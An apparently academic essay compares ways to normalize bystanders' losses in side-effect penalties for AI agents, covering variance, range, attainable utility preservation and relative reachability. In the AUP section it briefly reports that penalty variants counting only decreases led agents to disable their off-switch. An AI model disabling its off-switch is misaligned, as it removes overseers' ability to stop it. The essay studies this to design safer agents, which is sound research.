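Extreme values affect the standard deviation as well as the range. If Ben's single best state were worth 1,000 instead of 100, his range-normalized loss would fall by a factor of 10, from 0.25 to 0.025, and his loss in standard deviations would fall by a factor of 13, from 1.58 to 0.12. Under both measures, one very valuable state makes all his other gains and losses count for less. How often such states occur affects the standard deviation but not the range.

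### Equal say

The fullest argument for variance comes from moral philosophy. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) mostly discusses a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory uses its own unit to assign every option a number for how strong the reasons for choosing it are. The person wants to weight these numbers by their confidence in each theory and add them up. This is the bystander problem with moral theories in place of people and confidence in place of caring coefficients.

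Their test for a normalization is a principle of equal say. If someone is equally confident in two theories, the two should have, in some sense, equal influence over what that person does. For the robot, equal coefficients should give bystanders equal influence over its choices. (Whether influence is what we owe to people whose lift a robot may break is a moral question that the formulas can't answer.)

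The principle of equal say rules out two candidates. To cast doubt on range normalization, Amartya Sen pointed out that one could just as well set the worst outcome to 0 and make all the utilities add up to 1. If everybody has the same number of outcomes, this amounts to dividing by the gap between the mean and the worst value. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why one shouldn't equalize the gap between the best value and the mean. If one person has 19 states worth 10 and one worth 0, and another has 19 states worth 0 and one worth 10, they are mirror images, so a swing of 10 should count equally for both. Under Sepielli's version it counts as 20 for the first person and about 1.05 for the second, and under Sen's it is the reverse. This flaw doesn't show up in the running example because all three bystanders have values that are symmetric around the mean, so either version would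 simply double their range-normalized losses.

Range normalization passes the mirror test, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to it by comparing what they call bipolar and outlier theories. A bipolar theory puts nearly every option at one of two levels, such as permissible and forbidden. An outlier theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or extremely bad. Ana's values are bipolar, and Ben's have outliers.

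Their example is a woman named Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by telling a lie. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad under the second theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is under the first. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, that difference is worth 20 billion lives. Sophie would therefore have to let her family die even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%, because that fraction of 20 billion is still 200 lives.

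This is a strong case against range, but a weaker case for variance than it looks. On the strict theory, lying is at least two standard deviations worse than not lying, because the range is always at least that wide. If one option in a million reaches the utilitarian extremes and all the others are near the middle, the utilitarian standard deviation is ten million lives. With 1% confidence in the strict theory, the lie then counts as much as losing at least 200,000 lives, so Sophie still can't lie. For her to be allowed to lie to save a family of four, the extremes would need a combined weight below about four in ten quadrillion. Variance improves on range by a large factor, but whether that factor is large enough depends on how much weight the extreme options get, which the principle of equal say doesn't determine.

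### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a general, geometric definition of equal say. A person's values for n states form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the states assigns them the same number, and all such points lie on a straight line. A value function on that line has no influence on any decision. The further a function lies from the line, the more influence it has, so equal say means placing everybody's value function at the same distance from it.

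With two options, the value functions (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) have gaps of 5, 1 and 3 between their coordinates. Their straight-line distances from the line where both coordinates are equal are 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. Rescaling the functions so that their gaps are the same also makes these distances the same.

With n options, the nearest point on the line is the one that repeats the person's mean, so the distance is

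√( Σ (V_i(s) − m_i)² )

The paper's appendix calls this quantity the standard deviation, but it is the standard deviation multiplied by √n, because the formula doesn't divide the sum by n. The error is harmless as long as everyone's values cover the same list of states, because √n is then the same for everyone and equal distances mean equal variances. Ana's distance is 22.4, Ben's is 70.7 and Carla's is 12.8, in the same proportions as their standard deviations.

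That is true only of straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the nearest indifferent point has the person's median value in every coordinate, and equal distance means equal mean absolute deviation. If distance is the largest difference along any coordinate, the nearest indifferent point is halfway between the person's best and worst values in every coordinate. The distance is then half the range, and the same argument supports range normalization. Infinitely many other distances lie between these three.

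The choice of distance determines whether the robot counts Ana's or Ben's loss as larger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor straight-line distance because it is the only one in the family that treats all directions in the space alike. They admit that this preference is partly a matter of mathematical taste. A diagonal direction represents a blend of states, such as a bit more value with a broken lift and a bit less with a broken printer. It is hard to see why fairness between Ana and Ben should require such blends to count exactly like single states.

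One can also dispute the argument's first step. Distance from indifference summarizes a person's stake in all the states together, but the robot chooses between particular states. If we draw two states at random from the list, Ben is indifferent between them 81.5% of the time and Ana 50% of the time. Once their variances are equal, Ben has less influence than Ana over most choices and more over a few. Calling their influence equal is reasonable only if the robot will face a representative sample of choices.

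### Voting power

Another argument is based on the theory of elections, where a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the result when every combination of other votes is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how much decisions based on the sum would change if one theory, or one person, were given very slightly more weight.

Take a choice between two outcomes, A and B. Everyone else's normalized values add up to a lead for one of them, and we don't know which or by how much. Now add a small weight p on Ana's values, which favor A by a gap of d. She changes the decision only if B was ahead by less than roughly p · d. When all small leads are about equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to d. Averaged over all pairs of outcomes, her power is proportional to her mean absolute difference. If equal say means an equal chance of changing a decision, the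 right normalizer is therefore the mean absolute difference. (With more than two outcomes the result is the same, because a tiny weight almost never affects a choice between three at once.)

But a vote that saves someone from a pinprick is worth less than one that saves their life. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to count how much the person gains when their weight changes the decision. This gain is d, and the chance of changing the decision is also proportional to d, so the expected benefit is proportional to d². The average squared gap between two random draws is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected benefit means equalizing variance.

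This second version needs a unit for the gains, which is what was missing in the first place. The paper's solution is to require that the same scale be used to make decisions and to measure what people gain from them. Only variance normalization meets this requirement. But the requirement already assumes that one normalized unit of gain is equally large for everyone. Someone who doubts that people's gains are comparable has little reason to accept that and could stay with the first version, which only counts changed decisions. Ben's loss is 2.2 times Ana's by that measure, instead of 1.3 times.

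The theorem also assumes that, before the extra weight is added, every option is equally likely to be ahead, and that whether an option is available is independent of which others are. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls these assumptions relatively strong. A robot in an office building knows that nearly everyone wants the lift to work, so one person's preference for it rarely changes anything, while a preference about the temperature of the meeting room might. With three bystanders, each also has far more than a vanishingly small share of the total.

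Side-effect penalties also depart from the theorem by counting losses and ignoring gains. The two mirror-image people described earlier have the same standard deviation, 2.18. If each starts from their usual day, the one who usually has 10 can lose 4.6 standard deviations and the one who usually has 0 can lose nothing. So although equal variance gives them equal influence on a sum of values, the second person has no influence on a sum of losses.

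Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best statistical normalization because it is the only one that both of their arguments support when each is put in the form they consider most natural. Someone who finds another distance more natural, or prefers to count decisions, can use the same reasoning to arrive at a different normalizer.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have mostly defended normalizing by range. They call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism, after *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), which derives it from conditions on how society should combine its members' preferences.

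The conditions are weakened versions of those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking, agrees with everyone when they are unanimous, and has no dictator. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. No rule satisfies all these conditions.

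*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example of David Pearce's to show what Arrow's independence condition rules out. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of a curable illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, and a rule that uses only the rankings of x and y can't distinguish this from an ordinary majority. If we also asked each of the four about an option in which they are the one who dies, their answers would show that one toy matters very little compared with what else could happen to them. Dropping part of the independence condition lets society use this information.

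Dhillon and Mertens keep the part about redundant options. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) explains that an option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is just as good for everybody. Society's ranking of the other options must not depend on how people value the redundant one, as long as it stays redundant.

Variance normalization violates this condition. For example, two people might value outcome A at 1 and 0 respectively, B at 0 and 1, C at 0 and 0, and D at 1 and 1. They value a fifth outcome, E, at 1 and 0.5, so both consider it equivalent to a coin toss between A and D. The standard deviations of their values are 0.49 and 0.45, so B beats A because the second person's gain is larger when measured in standard deviations. If the first person instead valued E at 0.5, both would consider it equivalent to a coin toss between A and B. The standard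 deviations would then be equal, and A and B would tie, even though neither person's values for A and B had changed. With range normalization, A and B tie in both cases.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler version of the proof that shows what each condition does. It assumes that society respects unanimity, and that the rate at which society trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's depends only on those two people's preferences. Society then maximizes a weighted sum of range-normalized utilities in which each person's weight depends only on their own preferences. This still allows paternalism, such as giving less weight to people with bad taste, and variance normalization, which gives more weight to people whose values cluster in the middle. Requiring society to ignore redundant options rules out both, because each person's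 weight must then stay the same whatever they prefer. Treating people symmetrically then makes the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

The case for range over variance therefore depends on whether middling outcomes are redundant. For a constitution that must rank all conceivable options, it seems right that adding another middling option should change nothing. The robot's list is different, because its states have weights and describe how people's days usually go. A designer who thinks a drop is worse for someone who almost never experiences one will want the normalizer to depend on how often each state occurs, which the condition rules out.

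Range normalization has an advantage that doesn't depend on axioms, because its unit has a clear meaning. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure how strongly someone prefers one prospect to another by the change in their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Ana's loss of 0.60 is as bad for her as a drop of 60 percentage points in that chance. Ben values his usual day the same as a coin toss between his best and worst outcomes, so a 50% risk of losing it is equivalent to a drop of 25 points. Carla's loss is about 18 points. Karni and Weymark add one condition to Harsanyi's theorem, which is that society should be indifferent when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength by this measure and nobody else is affected. The unknown weights in Harsanyi's sum must then be equal. They acknowledge that treating these percentage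 points as equal between people is an ethical judgment.

Another advantage of the range is that it requires no probabilities. If Ana thinks the lift breaks down twice a year and Ben thinks it does so every week, calculating a standard deviation requires somebody's estimate. Brandl studies people who disagree about probabilities and derives a rule that averages their beliefs and adds up their range-normalized utilities. The averaged beliefs affect the expected losses, but not the normalizers.

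Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods also routinely normalize utilities, and *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects seven reasons for doing so. Normalization makes results independent of units. It shifts attention from the amount of utility people get to the fraction of their possible happiness they achieve. It gives voters an equal say and prevents anyone from dominating by reporting larger numbers. A utility between 0 and 1 can sometimes represent the probability that a person will like something. Normalization also makes it possible to prove that a method always achieves some fraction of the best total utility, which is hopeless when utilities have no limit.

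Aziz adds a seventh reason. If an outcome achieves, for example, 80% of the highest possible normalized total, no other outcome can make everybody more than 25% better off, since that would push the total above its maximum. This remains true if we multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number, so it holds even if we reject all comparisons of utility between people.

Aziz's reasons support choosing some common scale, but they don't favor range or any other particular scale. His standard assumption is that each person's utilities add up to 1. If everyone's worst item is worth nothing, this is the same as Sen's rule, which fails the mirror test.

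Range is also the only normalizer discussed here that treats mirror images alike, ignores redundant outcomes and stays the same when an outcome is listed twice, which counts in its favor.

### Incentives to exaggerate

If the robot asks people what they want, they may adjust their answers to get more protection. Multiplying every answer by ten won't help them under any of these methods, but misreporting how much they value some outcomes relative to others may help a lot.

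Suppose Carla thinks the robot is equally likely to face a choice between any two states. By the voting-power argument, the chance that her report changes the decision is proportional to the gap she reports, and if it does, she gains the true gap. She therefore wants to report large gaps where the true gaps are large. With range normalization, her best strategy is to report the maximum for every state above her average and the minimum for every state below it. Carla, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 9, would report only two kinds of day, like Ana. This increases her expected benefit by 36%. If everybody does the same, range normalization turns into approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not and the option with the most marks wins.

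With variance normalization, the bystander does best by reporting her values honestly. Pushing them to the extremes raises her standard deviation, so normalization shrinks all the gaps between them more, and her expected benefit falls by 13%.

This result depends on Carla and the robot agreeing about how likely each state is to matter. If they disagree, her best report multiplies each state's distance from her average by the ratio of her probability to the robot's. A state that she considers ten times as likely as the robot does gets ten times the emphasis, because the robot gives it little weight when computing her standard deviation. A similar objection from voting theory is that people rarely agree about which outcomes are likely, and that variance normalization then encourages worse strategic behavior than range normalization does.

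The running example supports the objection. Suppose Carla finds out that the job threatens to take her from a state she values at 2 to one she values at 0. Under range normalization, she can report her baseline as her best state, which raises her normalized loss from 0.18 to 0.80, enough to overtake Ana. Under variance normalization, she can report the baseline as her best state, the threatened state as her worst and everything else as halfway between. This raises her loss from 0.56 to 3.58, more than twice Ben's. Lying multiplies her loss by 4.5 under range normalization and by 6.4 under variance normalization. Under range normalization, at least, nobody's loss can exceed 1.

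A robot that asks people about tomorrow's repair is usually in this second situation, where everyone knows what the question is about. The incentive argument for variance is more convincing when people describe their values once, long before anyone knows which decisions will follow. Good decisions matter as well as honest answers, and a method that people can exploit may still lead to decent ones. Approval voting at least favors options that many people find acceptable.

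### An agreement that leaves one side worse off

Even honest reports on a fair common scale don't guarantee everyone an acceptable result. Treutlein studies agents who can't communicate but reason so similarly that each can expect the others to cooperate if it does. One proposal is for them all to maximize the sum of their variance-normalized utilities. Treutlein argues against this with a game in which two players each choose between a and b.

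| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b | a | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b | b | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without any agreement, both players choose a, because a is better for each of them whatever the other does. They get 0 each. The two variances are equal, so variance normalization leaves the comparison between the players as it is, and the highest sum is in the third row. Player 1 gives up 1 so that player 2 can gain 3. A rational player 1 would refuse, since cooperating leaves it worse off than not cooperating. (Treutlein divides by the undivided sum of squares, 10 for both players, and calls it the variance. This changes nothing here.)

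The example counts equally against every other statistical normalization. Adding 3 to player 1's four utilities gives player 2's four utilities in a different order, so every measure of spread, including the range, is the same for both. The problem comes from adding up gains and losses, and no choice of scale can prevent it. A penalty based only on losses would count the loss of 1 in moving from the first row to the third and ignore any gains, so an agent that cared only about the penalty would stay with the first row.

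### A wish about something nobody can affect

Two hypothetical neighbors agree about everything in the building. For both, everyday life has a value of 10 on good days and 0 on bad days, which are equally common. One of them also values a universe with life in the Andromeda galaxy 90 points more than one without it. Nobody can affect whether that life exists, so the two neighbors behave identically.

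Range normalization gives the neighbor with the passionate wish a tenth as much protection against an equal loss as the other neighbor. The first neighbor's values run from 0 to 100, with the wish taking up nine tenths of that range, while the second's run from 0 to 10. If a broken lift makes each of them lose 5, the loss counts as 0.05 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Variance normalization does no better if the chance of life in Andromeda is 50%. The two neighbors' standard deviations are then 45.3 and 5, so the same loss counts as 0.11 for the first neighbor and 1 for the second. If the chance of life is only 1%, the first neighbor's standard deviation falls to 10.3 and the loss counts as 0.49, about half as much as the second neighbor's. The first neighbor's range stays at 100 however small the chance becomes, as long as life in Andromeda is included as a possibility.

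Noise in learned value functions can also make an indifferent person's losses look large. A passer-by who doesn't care about the building should have a range of zero, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a person's values unscaled to avoid dividing by zero. But noise in the data keeps a robot's estimates from all being exactly equal. If it assigns this person values between 5.00 and 5.01, a drop of 0.01 counts as a loss of the entire range, which is larger than Ana's loss.

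In the neighbors' case, the problem would disappear if the robot compared only outcomes that someone could bring about. Whether there is life in Andromeda would then be the same in every outcome, and the two neighbors' value functions would have the same range and standard deviation.

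## Normalizing by attainable value

Attainable-value normalization divides a bystander's loss by what the bystander could have achieved without the agent's action, or by the gap between two achievable returns, where a return is the total reward from a whole run. It counts only outcomes that somebody can bring about. The idea comes from a penalty that protects an agent's own future options and involves no bystanders.

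### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method meant to limit the damage agents do even when their designers have given them the wrong goal. If a factory robot wrecks expensive machines in pursuit of a mistaken goal, correcting the goal afterwards is too late. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real one and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary ones.

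The Q-value Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible from then on. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

In the experiments, each trial used 30 auxiliary functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These random goals don't matter to anyone, but wedging a crate in a corner makes many of them harder to pursue. The agent therefore avoided doing so, even without an instruction to leave crates alone.

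The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The variants that penalized only decreases did disable it. This reason doesn't apply to a penalty for harm to bystanders, so L_i still counts only decreases in value.

Since the size of a Q-value is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

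SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where R is the original reward and λ sets how much the penalty matters.

This division gives λ the same meaning in different environments. In the tests, reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so all the Q-values drop to zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. The ratio is exactly 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, it never finishes, whichever random functions it has and whatever the layout of the room. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. (The threshold is 1 only because the goal pays 1. If the goal paid 10, the threshold would be 10.)

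In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP without SCALE in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. They divided the penalty only by the number of auxiliary functions, which was usually one, and tuned λ by experiment on one of the easier tasks. The default was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. At the default, it earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. AUP can therefore work without SCALE, but the designer has to search for the value of λ at which the agent stops moving.

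### Pooled division

SCALE is a single number for the whole set of functions, so it can't change their relative weights. In the running example, the summed penalty is 32.6 and the three baselines add up to 10 + 50 + 2 = 62, so the scaled penalty is 32.6/62, or 0.53. Ben's loss contributes 25/62, or 0.40, which is still 77% of the total.

The result of 0.53 is a weighted average of the fractions that the three people lose of their own baselines, which are 0.60 for Ana, 0.50 for Ben and 0.80 for Carla. Each person's weight is their share of the 62, which gives Ben 81%, Ana 16% and Carla 3%. If the robot had learned values for Ben that were a tenth as large, his weight would be 29% and Ana's 59%.

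The pooled penalty would then be 10.1/17, or 0.59. This is almost unchanged, although Ben's share of it has fallen from 77% to 25%. Whatever units the robot uses for the three people, the penalty for this job stays between 0.50 and 0.80. A designer who checks only whether the total is stable will therefore miss the problem.

In the appendix to *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty stays the same if all the auxiliary functions are multiplied by the same positive number and the same constant is added to each. The proof doesn't cover cases where Ben's function changes and Ana's doesn't.

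Even when every auxiliary reward is changed in the same way, the proof establishes full invariance only if SCALE is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. The usual SCALE depends on any constant added to the rewards. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to every Q-value if the agent acts indefinitely. Because the original Q-values can't exceed 250, SCALE at least doubles and the scaled penalty falls by at least half, even though the best policy for every auxiliary goal stays the same.

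None of this matters much for AUP's original purpose. The random functions all have rewards between 0 and 1 and don't represent anybody, so it isn't unfair to anyone if one of them dominates. But when the functions represent Ana, Ben and Carla, letting one dominate can be unfair to the other two.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general formula that does have room for individual normalizers:

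Σ w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(s′))

Here x ranges over sources of value, f turns each change into a penalty, and w_x is "a weighting or normalizing factor". For AUP, Krakovna and colleagues set every w_x to 1 divided by the number of functions. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this field, Naiff and Goel (2023) set it to 1 divided by SCALE. Both choices give every function the same weight. If x ranges over bystanders, f keeps only the losses and w_i = α_i / c_i, the formula becomes the normalized sum rule.

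### Dividing by each bystander's own baseline

The obvious way to adapt AUP to several people is to give each of them their own divisor:

c_i = V_i(baseline)

The normalized loss is then the fraction of the person's prospects that the agent's action destroys.

| | Expected loss | Baseline | Loss divided by 62 | Loss divided by own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 25 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
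| Carla | 1.6 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Carla now has the largest loss. She had the smallest when we divided by range, but a drop of 2 is everything she has at her baseline. All three people in this example drop to 0 if the job goes wrong, so the fraction each expects to lose equals their risk of an accident. Losing everything counts as 1 for everybody, whether they start on their best day, like Ana, or on one of their worse days, like Carla.

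Normalizing by attainable value has some appeal as a measure of harm, because each person's unit of value cancels out and someone with little left gets more protection for what remains. A drop of 1 counts as 0.50 for Carla when her baseline is 2, and as 0.125 when it is 8. But this extra protection depends on where zero is on her scale, and the robot has no evidence about where it should be.

### The need for a zero

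Percentages make sense only for quantities with a meaningful zero. A temperature drop from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is a fall of 50%, but the same drop in Fahrenheit, from 68 to 50, is a fall of 26%. Value functions have the same problem, because a constant added to all of a person's values cancels out of the loss but not out of the baseline.

| Constant added to all Carla's values | Baseline | Value after an accident | Expected loss | Normalized loss |
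|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 1.6 | Undefined |
| −3 | −1 | −3 | 1.6 | −1.60 |

Carla makes the same choices in all four rows. In the second row, her normalized loss goes from the largest to the smallest. In the last row, her loss reduces the total penalty, so the robot is rewarded for harming her.

Negative baselines are common because many test environments give the agent a reward of −1 per step. In the Craft World experiment of Alamdari and colleagues, the second agent gets −33 if the learner returns the key and −123 if it doesn't. With the returned key as the baseline, the loss is 90 and the normalized loss is 90/−33, or −2.7. Adding 123 to both totals would change the normalized loss to 1, and adding 1,000 would change it to 0.09.

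Taking the absolute value of a negative baseline removes the sign, but dividing by it then gives extra weight to people who are already close to their goal. Suppose an obstacle adds five steps to two people's walks, and one of them is 5 steps from the door and the other 100. The first person's normalized loss is 5/5 = 1 and the second's is 5/100 = 0.05. When values are positive, dividing by the baseline instead gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

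The neighbor who hopes for life in Andromeda still gets too little protection. If the chance of life there is 50%, the hope adds 45 to this neighbor's value, so the baseline on a good day is 55 instead of 10. Losing 5 because of a broken lift counts as 0.09 for this neighbor and 0.50 for the other.

AUP avoids these difficulties because its designers choose the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues allow the sum of Q-values as SCALE only if all auxiliary rewards are positive. A finished episode has a value of exactly zero because it yields no further reward. For people, somebody has to decide what counts as having nothing left and therefore has a value of zero.

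One option is to use the worst state on the robot's list. The divisor is then V_i(baseline) minus the lowest value, which is 10 for Ana, 50 for Ben and 2 for Carla, regardless of any constant added to V_i. However, the worst state may be extreme. If the list also included a fire that Carla values at −98, her divisor would rise from 2 to 100 and her normalized loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.016.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object for a related reason to using the worst case as the lower reference point. The worst possible outcome is what a capable and malicious AI would cause, whereas the usual concern is about an AI that does harm while pursuing something else. They instead propose the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the person wants. In the computer game Minecraft, such a course of events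 might produce a world in which every block is random. It would contain none of the player's buildings, but it would be very unlikely to contain the buildings the player most detests.

Performance is then catastrophic to degree η if the loss is at least η times the gap between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. In their grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Multiplying the person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the degree, because the multiplier scales the loss and the gap equally and the constant cancels out of both.

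The definition covers one designer's preferences, and extending it to bystanders would complicate it. A building with its parts in random positions is a heap of rubble, and compared with that, a broken lift is a minor loss for everybody. The divisor for Carla would be the difference in value to her between the existing building and the rubble, so if the building does little for her, her losses count for more. If she would be better off with the rubble, the difference is negative and the definition has no meaning, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

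### Gaps between attainable returns

We can also avoid choosing a zero by subtracting one attainable return from another. The most direct version uses the best and worst returns that any policy achieves from the baseline state:

c_i = max J_i(π) − min J_i(π)

where J_i(π) is the return that bystander i can expect under policy π. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar calculation in research on misspecified rewards, called normalized regret. It divides the shortfall from the best possible return by this gap.

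An alternative, which we can call max-mean normalization, is to normalize by the gap between the best return and the return of a policy that picks actions at random. This gap is the most return that someone who knew nothing about their own preferences could expect to gain by learning them, since without that knowledge they could only choose at random.

Both gaps have an advantage over the baseline value and over the range across states. Potential shaping cancels out of them, because both returns start from the same state. The neighbor's hope about Andromeda cancels too, because no policy affects it. (Shaping can still distort the loss itself.)

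We have to decide whose policies to consider. If they are the robot's, the gap is between the best and worst outcomes the robot could bring about for Carla. A robot that can rebuild her office or burn it down has a much larger divisor than one that can only change light bulbs. If both break the same lift, the more powerful robot gets the smaller penalty. Someone with few options of their own may also have a large gap, because the robot could help or hurt them so much.

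If the policies are the bystander's own, the result depends on which alternatives remain open to the bystander. Suppose Carla can, at her baseline, choose between several ways of spending the day, and she takes the best one, worth 2. Her expected loss is 1.6 in every row below.

| Carla's options at the baseline | Divided by baseline value | Divided by best minus worst | Divided by best minus random |
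|---|---|---|---|
| Nine worth 2, one worth 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| One worth 2, nine worth 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| One worth 2, one worth 1.8 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 16.00 |
| Only one, worth 2 | 0.80 | Undefined | Undefined |

Dividing by the best return minus the worst gives a tiny divisor for a bystander whose few remaining options are all about equally good. Even a small loss then counts as a very large one, and if only one option is left, the divisor is zero. This extra weight depends on how similar the options are in value, so someone with one tolerable option and one terrible one gets none. The worst return is also awkward to define, because it may come from something nobody would do, such as burning their own desk.

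Max-mean normalization has the same problem when there is only one option. Like Sepielli's version for states, it also treats mirror images differently. The same loss counts nine times as much for the Carla in the first row, who has nine good options, as for the Carla in the second, who has one. A penalty meant to protect people with few good options should give more weight to the second Carla's loss.

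Turner and colleagues' alternative SCALE, the penalty for a mild action, can be adapted in the same way. The robot would divide each person's losses by their loss from a harmless action, such as vacuuming the corridor. This removes both the unit and the constant, but it assumes that vacuuming bothers everybody equally. If the corridor is the only way to Carla's office, she loses more from vacuuming than the others do, so her other losses count for less. If Ben doesn't use the corridor at all, his losses would be divided by zero.

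### Dividing by an expert's return

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, do give each learned reward function its own divisor. Their method combines the norms of several people, called experts, who demonstrate how to behave. It first uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to find, for each expert, a reward function f_i and a policy π_i that imitates the expert. It then divides each reward function by the absolute value of the return that this policy earns:

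f_i(s, a) / |J_i(π_i)|

After this step, every expert's imitator has a return of either 1 or −1 on that expert's own scale.

The division is meant to stabilize the next stage of learning, in which someone compares pairs of the agent's runs and says which is better. The agent uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a weight for each reward function from these answers. The weights are bounded, but if one function produced returns in the thousands, a single answer would count as almost conclusive under this model and rule out most of the possible weights. Peschl and colleagues point out that the method is otherwise less sensitive to differences in scale, because it learns the weights from people's judgments.

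In one test, six people are lost on a small grid that also contains a fire extinguisher. The agent earns 0.1 for every step it spends at the extinguisher, and it learns a second reward function from demonstrations of rescuing people. The simulated judge always prefers the run that saves more people and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone but had less time left for the extinguisher. After 25, it saved everyone and spent as much of the remaining time as it could at the extinguisher.

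Those comparisons can correct a poor choice of divisor. If dividing by the return makes rescues count for too little, the judge keeps preferring the runs with more rescues, and the weight on rescues rises. A side-effect penalty with fixed caring coefficients lacks this correction. If the robot divided Carla's loss by the return of a policy that imitates her and multiplied it by a coefficient of 1, nobody would check the result against Ben's.

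Dividing by the expert's return has the same weakness as dividing by the baseline value, because the return changes when we add a constant to the rewards and can be close to zero. If a bystander who can achieve little has a small positive return, each of their losses counts for more. In an environment with a negative reward for each step, a bystander who needs a very long time to achieve anything has a large negative return, so dividing by its absolute value makes their losses count for less.

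### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not using anyone's preferences. They measure which states the agent can still reach. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average fall in reachability over all the states in the set S:

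(1/|S|) · Σ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(s′; s))

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so none needs a normalizer. Both endpoints also have clear meanings, unlike the zero on Carla's scale.

An earlier measure of the same kind depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It also ranged from 0 to 1, but it gave the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so the agent received the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over many states solves this, since breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one.

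To use the measure for bystanders, the robot would calculate what each of them can reach by their own actions. But the average gives every state the same weight, so losing access to a broom cupboard counts as much as losing access to one's office. It also gives little protection to people who could reach only a few places to begin with. Suppose that a building has 100 rooms and that distance doesn't matter. If one visitor can enter 80 rooms and the robot blocks 40 of them, the loss is 0.40. If another can enter only two and the robot blocks one, the loss is 0.01. Dividing by each visitor's own baseline would give 0.50 for both. (The word "relative" in the name refers to the comparison with the baseline state and doesn't mean that the loss is a proportion.)

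### Recent work on harm to bystanders

Attainable-value normalization has no standard definition for several bystanders. Researchers still build on AUP. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of it as one of five utility functions for an agent that accepts correction. But papers from 2025 and 2026 that measure harm to other people or agents tend to use raw differences or raw returns.

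*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the fall in several Q-value functions relative to doing nothing at that step. This is close to the bystander penalty, but it divides only by the number of functions. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several measures of fairness between agents, including the lowest expected return and the product of all the returns, and applies them without rescaling the returns. The lowest return depends on the unit used for each agent's returns. Changing one agent's unit doesn't affect how the product ranks policies, because multiplying that agent's returns by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every policy, but the product still needs a meaningful zero.

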